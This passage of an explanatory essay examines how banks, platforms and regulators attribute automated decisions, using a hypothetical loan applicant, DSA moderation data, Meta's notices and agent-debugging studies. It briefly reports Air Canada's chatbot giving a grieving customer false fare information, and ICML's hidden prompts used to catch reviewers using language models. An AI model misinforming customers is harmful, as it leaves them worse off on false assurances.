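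The bank can change this result by changing the order of its checks. If it looks for bankruptcies first and stops when it finds one, A fails only one component, and a letter giving only the bankruptcy as the reason is accurate. She would find out about her score when she next applied.

Even where the component is clear, the lender has some choice over the reasons. The commentary accepts more than one way to pick them from a scoring model. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another with the average for all applicants. Suppose more points mean lower risk:

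| Factor | A's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| debts | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| length of credit history | 12 | 30 | 35 |

Compared with people who just passed, A is 15 points short on debts and 18 on credit history, so credit history comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 35 points short on debts and 23 on credit history, so debts come first. The letter can list both factors when there are only two. If there were twenty factors and the letter had room for three, the two methods could produce different letters, and both would be lawful.

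The letter doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against A or mention that a model or a rule was involved, so she gets reasons from the right component without learning what it was.

The reasons must also describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The invented bank risks breaking this rule because its language model never receives A's score, so any reason it generates for the score is a guess. The bank would have to select the reasons in ordinary code and use the language model only to word them.

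### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that use this technology for significant decisions must tell people before using it, generally let them opt out, and explain on request its logic and how its output led to the decision. Businesses already using it for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements.

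The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. Human review takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The officer who confirms fifty refusals at once wouldn't meet these conditions.

A would get little from this, even in California, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that banks collect under the federal financial privacy law. That exemption probably covers most of her loan file. Someone turned down for a job by a similar pipeline would have a better claim.

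### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online services, so it does not cover A's loan. But if she complains about the bank on a social network and the network removes her post, Article 17 requires the network to send her a statement of reasons. The statement must, among other things, explain any use of automated means in the decision and say whether automated means found the post.

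Platforms other than the smallest must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. One field records whether detection was automated, and another whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. Few laws require routine public attribution like this, which lets outsiders compare what companies report.

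In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from two months. Most of the moderation decisions involved automated detection and automated decision-making, but X reported using no automation. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million records from the database's first 100 days, covering the eight largest social networks. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies.

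Both studies cover the first months of a new system, and the platforms may have improved since. Some of the differences may also reflect how the networks actually moderate. But the categories allow networks to report the same process differently. If a classifier flags a user's post and a moderator approves the removal two seconds later, one network could report a partially automated decision, while another could report automated detection followed by a non-automated decision. Neither entry would show whether the moderator had read the post or which classifier had flagged it.

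## Effects of disclosure on users, overseers and accountability

A law that makes a company disclose how it reached a decision is useful only if someone can act on what the company discloses. Singh and colleagues describe accountability as working out who is responsible for an event and who owes whom an explanation of it. Knowing which component decided ought to help with both. Suppose the bankruptcy on applicant A's file is her brother's. If the bank knows that its bankruptcy rule contributed to her refusal, an engineer can trace the mistake to the way the rule matches names and fix it. A regulator can ask the manager in charge of the rule to explain it. Applicant A can dispute the bankruptcy instead of arguing about her debts.

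Each of these steps has some evidence in its favour, and each can fail even when the attribution is correct.

### Tracing a fault to one step

The evidence that disclosure helps is strongest for tracing failures to a component. *Position* (2026) argues, in a discussion of tests for coding agents, that an engineer can tell from a score for the whole system that something failed, but not what to fix. Without measurements of each part, engineers resort to removing whichever part they suspect.

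*AgentEval* (2026) describes a tool that scores every step of an agent's work. In one case, somebody had replaced a structured instruction in a customer-service agent's prompt with a looser one. The tool detected a drop in quality that started at the step that prepares an account lookup and spread to later steps. The team undid the change within hours. In simulated updates, 88% of the tool's alarms were correct, and it caught 94% of the declines. Testing only the final result required four times as many cases to reach the same statistical power.

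The results were less clear-cut in real use. Of the 23 declines the tool reported during a pilot, 8 were genuine, 12 were borderline and 3 were false alarms. The tool was also worse at finding causes than at detecting failures. On three internal systems, it detected 86% to 92% of failures but scored only 0.64 to 0.78 at identifying the root cause, and its root-cause score dropped more sharply than its detection rate on outside benchmarks. The customer-service team could also simply undo a recent change, an option that an engineer investigating an old bankruptcy rule may not have.

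### Choosing what to repair

The part that made an error is not always the best part to repair, as Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). They studied a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the best one. The researchers had no perfect version of any part, so they paid online workers to correct each part's output by hand. They passed the corrected output to the rest of the system and had workers rate the new captions. The table gives the results for 1,000 images.

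| Part corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| none | 57.8% |
| detector | 68.0% |
| language model | 59.3% |
| reranker | 73.6% |
| all three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most, because a good final choice can make up for earlier mistakes. For about 81% of the images, at least one of the reranker's ten best captions was satisfactory. A bank that used attribution scores to decide which components to repair could therefore spend money on the wrong ones.

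When workers corrected only the verbs in the detector's list, 57.1% of images had a satisfactory caption, seven fewer images than with no correction. That small a difference may be due to chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. The detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the error, the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, so it produced a worse caption, about a person.

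People made these corrections, so the table shows roughly what near-perfect components would achieve, and real improvements would probably achieve less. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with rebuilding a component and finding that the change makes little difference.

Later work found that real improvements can cause the same problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can make the models that depend on it perform worse, even after engineers retrain them. One example was a system that detects cars and pedestrians.

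*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tested new versions of four parts that surround a coding agent's model: its memory, tools, system prompt and the software that controls its steps. Added one at a time, three of them raised the agent's score by a total of 11.1 percentage points, and the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. All four together raised it by 7.3 points, less than the 8.8-point sum of the separate changes. Three of the parts prompted the agent to check its work before finishing, so combining them wasted its limited turns on repeated checks.

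*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports the result closest to applicant A's case. No agent succeeded on its own at body tracking, the pipeline's weakest stage. When the researchers replaced that stage's output with the correct answer, the final stage still failed in every trial. There were only a few trials, but the failures are consistent with a second obstacle. Similarly, correcting A's bankruptcy record would still not get her the loan.

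Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 reports of failures in working systems and found that many arose where components meet, including cases where every component was correct but the combination failed. Some of their remedies work without attribution. A "circuit breaker", which stops calls to a component that keeps failing, reduced the spread of failures by 89% in experiments with planted faults. Checks on output quality caught 73% of silent declines before they affected users. A bank can therefore limit the damage while looking for the cause.

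*Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites research showing that many apparent repairs to language-model agents succeed by chance, so engineers have to compare them with running the agent again unrepaired. One existing method accepts a repair if it succeeds in at least two of three reruns. If the unrepaired agent would succeed on 40% of reruns, a useless repair would pass that test 35% of the time. The rerun should also use the model that will do the job in practice, because a repair that works for one model may not work for another.

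Most research on finding faults stops short of repairing them. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, reports that researchers still judge fault-finding methods mainly by whether they locate the right agent or step, which is only weakly connected to whether a repair follows. A high score for locating faults in logs is therefore not yet evidence that a system will improve.

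### How people react to automated decisions

Applicants may also respond differently depending on who they think decided. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 online experiment in the United States by Min Kyung Lee. Participants saw an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a manager's, and felt worse about them, for tasks that people associate with human skills, such as hiring and evaluating work. They saw the two as equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling. Lending has elements of both kinds of task, so it's hard to predict from this experiment how A would react.

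How people react to an algorithm's decision also depends on the outcome. In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Yalcin, Lim and colleagues ran ten studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects them. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but the difference was smaller for rejections. The researchers explain this by suggesting that people like to take credit for a success, which is easier if a person chose them, but can blame a failure on either. If this holds for loans, telling A that software refused her would do the bank less harm than it might fear.

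Those experiments compared a human with a machine. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann studied a case closer to a hybrid system, in which a person or organisation discloses that they used AI. Across thirteen experiments, participants trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who said nothing. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect. But participants lost even more trust when a third party exposed the use of AI. Staying silent is therefore the best way for a company to keep people's trust only if it is confident that nobody will find out.

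If a bank's software is unreliable, its customers ought to trust it less, so a loss of trust isn't always a harm. A better test of disclosure would give people both right and wrong decisions and measure whether they challenged more of the wrong ones. Studies of trust are also hard to combine. The review of attitudes cites an earlier examination of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that the papers often defined trust incompletely or not at all.

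### Meta's test of telling users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried this kind of disclosure on its users. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (Oversight Board, 2024) describes a case in which a classifier removed a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allow nudity for medical purposes. The Oversight Board, an independent group of human rights experts that reviews Meta's moderation, recommended that the company tell users when automation acts against their posts. Facebook (2021), as Meta was then called, agreed to test the idea.

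From September to November 2021, Meta told a small group of users whether automation or a human reviewer had removed their posts. Meta (2021) planned to check whether these users better understood who had removed their posts, and to watch for a rise in appeals and repeat violations. In February 2022, Meta reported that it had analysed the effects on perceived fairness, appeals and later violations, and that it would go ahead with the notices. It gave no sample size or results, so outsiders can't tell whether appeals rose or fell. Its decision to go ahead suggests that the notices did not cause serious problems for the company.

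Meta then began a pilot in France. According to Meta (2022), the new messages also explained the policy behind a disabled account and mentioned possible legal consequences. Those additions, rather than the label about automation, could therefore have caused any change in users' behaviour. The Oversight Board later classed its recommendation as one that Meta said it had carried out, or was already following, without publishing evidence.

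Even a published rise in appeals would be hard to interpret unless Meta also reported how many of the additional appeals succeeded. The rise could mean that more wrongful removals were being corrected, or that reviewers were spending more time on appeals against justified removals.

### A human mistake repeated by software

Meta's categories of "automated" and "human" do not fit another case from the Oversight Board. Meta keeps banks of images that human reviewers have judged, and its software acts on new copies. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of these banks, so the software removed the cartoon across the platform. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% succeeded, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

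An accurate notice would need a full sentence: "Our software removed your post because it matched an image that a reviewer had previously judged to break our rules." Saying only that automation had removed the post would have been true, but it would have directed suspicion at software that had matched the image correctly. If the notice had said that a human decided, which was partly true, the user might have thought someone had looked at their post. Meta acknowledged in 2022 that it had not settled how to count cases where a machine applies one reviewer's decision widely.

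A notice like that might also have helped correct the bank. About 210 people won their appeals, but each appeal restored only one post, and nobody at Meta used the pattern to check the original entry. If the notices had identified the shared cause, users or journalists could have pointed it out. Meta (2023) later set up a working group whose tasks include ensuring that staff reassess banked images with high rates of appeal.

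Users also need to know whether a person or an automated system handled their appeal. In one case, a classifier's score led to the removal of a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and to the rejection of the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage.

Being able to reply may matter more to people than knowing who decided. Meta added an option for users to explain the context of a post when they appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate-speech rules, and eight in ten of those appealing used the option. Interviews and other qualitative research for Meta found that people feel heard only if the review works more like a dialogue. If a letter to A cites a bankruptcy that is actually her brother's, it therefore helps her most if she can send proof of the error to someone who can change the record.

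### Blaming the component or the nearest person

A company can use attribution to try to shift responsibility onto its own software. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the site correctly stated that he could not. When he asked for the money back, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

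The airline was right that the chatbot had produced the false statement. This was useful to whoever had to repair the website, but it didn't change who owed Moffatt the money, because the airline was responsible for both the chatbot and the page. Singh and colleagues write that accountability normally falls on people and organisations, including for machines under their control. Attribution matters more to liability when different companies run different components. Even then, the bank would still owe A an explanation, whatever it could recover from its supplier.

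Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. The bank's loan officer is clearly at risk of this because her name is on every refusal. A report that she "made the decision" would be correct about her formal authority but could still be unfair to her.

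A log that contains only a human reviewer's confirmation of an AI system's output makes her easy to blame for the decision. If the log also shows that she had ten seconds for each file, saw only the score and needed her manager's approval to disagree, there is reason to hold whoever designed her job responsible. Any disclosure that names a human reviewer should therefore state what she was able to see and change.

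### Too much detail and false impressions

A notice can contain too much detail to be useful. A full trace of A's case would bury the two facts she needs among timestamps, model versions and the text of every retrieved passage. Detail can also introduce errors. Meta's moderation systems were most accurate at identifying which broad policy a post had broken, and Meta warned that a specific but wrong explanation could be worse for users than a broader, correct one. Companies also have reason to withhold detail because it can help people probe a safeguard, as Anthropic argued over Fable 5.

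The letter should still be specific. The bank knows exactly which checks A failed, so even a short letter can state them correctly. The bank can keep the rest of the record for someone with the training and authority to examine it.

A more serious objection is that attribution can make a system run by fixed rules appear to exercise judgement. The bank might write that "a loan officer, assisted by AI, assessed your application", when two automatic checks had decided the outcome and the officer had confirmed fifty refusals at once. The officer and the AI did both take part, but the sentence leaves out the checks. The anti-money-laundering pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited would give the same impression, because a rule made most of the decisions that its language model justified.

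Removing a component and measuring the change in accuracy would not fully reveal this because, as Chaughule and colleagues point out, the test can't distinguish a judge that agrees with a rule from one that copies the information the rule uses. The bank should at least have to disclose how often the officer has changed a refusal before it describes her work as an assessment. Planted errors could then show whether she would notice a bad refusal.

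### When nobody owns the judgement

These remedies all assume that someone can separate the contributions. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that this is often impossible when people work closely with AI. A person may write every sentence of a document while the AI supplies its central idea, or the AI may write most of the text while following the person's plan, and the finished document looks much the same either way. Ye is most concerned about "unowned judgment", a decision or claim shaped by AI that no person or institution is prepared to defend.

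The methods that separate the score from the bankruptcy rule would not show who chose the bank's cut-off. For example, a credit manager might ask a language model for a sensible range and get 0.65 to 0.75. An analyst might then use the same model to prepare a chart that makes 0.70 look best, and a committee might approve that number. An auditor could rerun the language model with a different suggestion, but could not replay how the manager and the committee would have responded to it.

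Ye's main examples come from peer review and journalism. The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts in 2026 to find reviewers who had broken a ban on using language models, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. Ye argues that detecting AI use shows little about whether a reviewer understood and could defend the criticisms. A reviewer can take responsibility for a machine-generated objection that he has checked and agrees with, but not for one he pastes in without being able to evaluate it.

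In journalism, the problem is that staff conceal their use of AI. Ye cites interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where staff widely used AI for drafting, translation and editing but were often reluctant to discuss it, because colleagues might see it as a sign of laziness or weak editorial care. The experiments by Schilke and Reimann suggest that this fear is reasonable. A system that records contributions may therefore push people towards private tools that it can't track, and it will then record the AI's work as theirs.

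Ye proposes that institutions record what role the AI played, not just whether someone used it, and protect people who disclose that role from automatic penalties. Ye also proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", where a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, answer challenges and take responsibility for corrections. Institutions would not need to record every prompt. The bank could set checkpoints for the 0.70 cut-off, the wording of the bankruptcy rule, the officer's confirmation and the template for the letter.

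Ye supports this proposal with two illustrative cases but reports no trial of it. Its obvious weakness is that an officer can tick fifty boxes claiming ownership as quickly as she can confirm fifty refusals. The bank could check her claims by asking her to explain a few randomly chosen files to a colleague. It would also have to let her reverse decisions she can't defend, or the checkpoint would only formalise her place in the moral crumple zone.

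### What each person needs to know about applicant A

Singh and colleagues note that the person to whom an organisation is accountable depends on the circumstances, and that the law usually asks for high-level information instead of a system's inner workings. One record can supply a different account to each reader:

| Reader | What she has to decide | What she needs | What she can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
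| applicant A | what to dispute, and whether to apply again | both obstacles, the fact that either was enough, the main factors behind her score, the source of the bankruptcy record, and a contact who can change the result | model names, timestamps, Shapley credit |
| auditor | whether the bank's account is true and its process lawful | both results, the order of the checks, the rule that combines them, the method and null policies behind any attribution, what the officer saw and could change, who owns the cut-off, and protection against later edits | details of A's life that played no part in the decision |
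| engineer | what to repair, and whether the repair works | each step's inputs, outputs and version, a way to rerun the case, and similar cases for comparison | A's name, and who is legally liable |

A Shapley credit of one half for each check could help an auditor who has the null policies, but applicant A might misread it. If the bankruptcy is her brother's, an engineer who repairs the name-matching and reruns A's case would still get a refusal, which could make the repair look useless. The engineer would have to test the repair on people like applicant C, whom only the rule stops.
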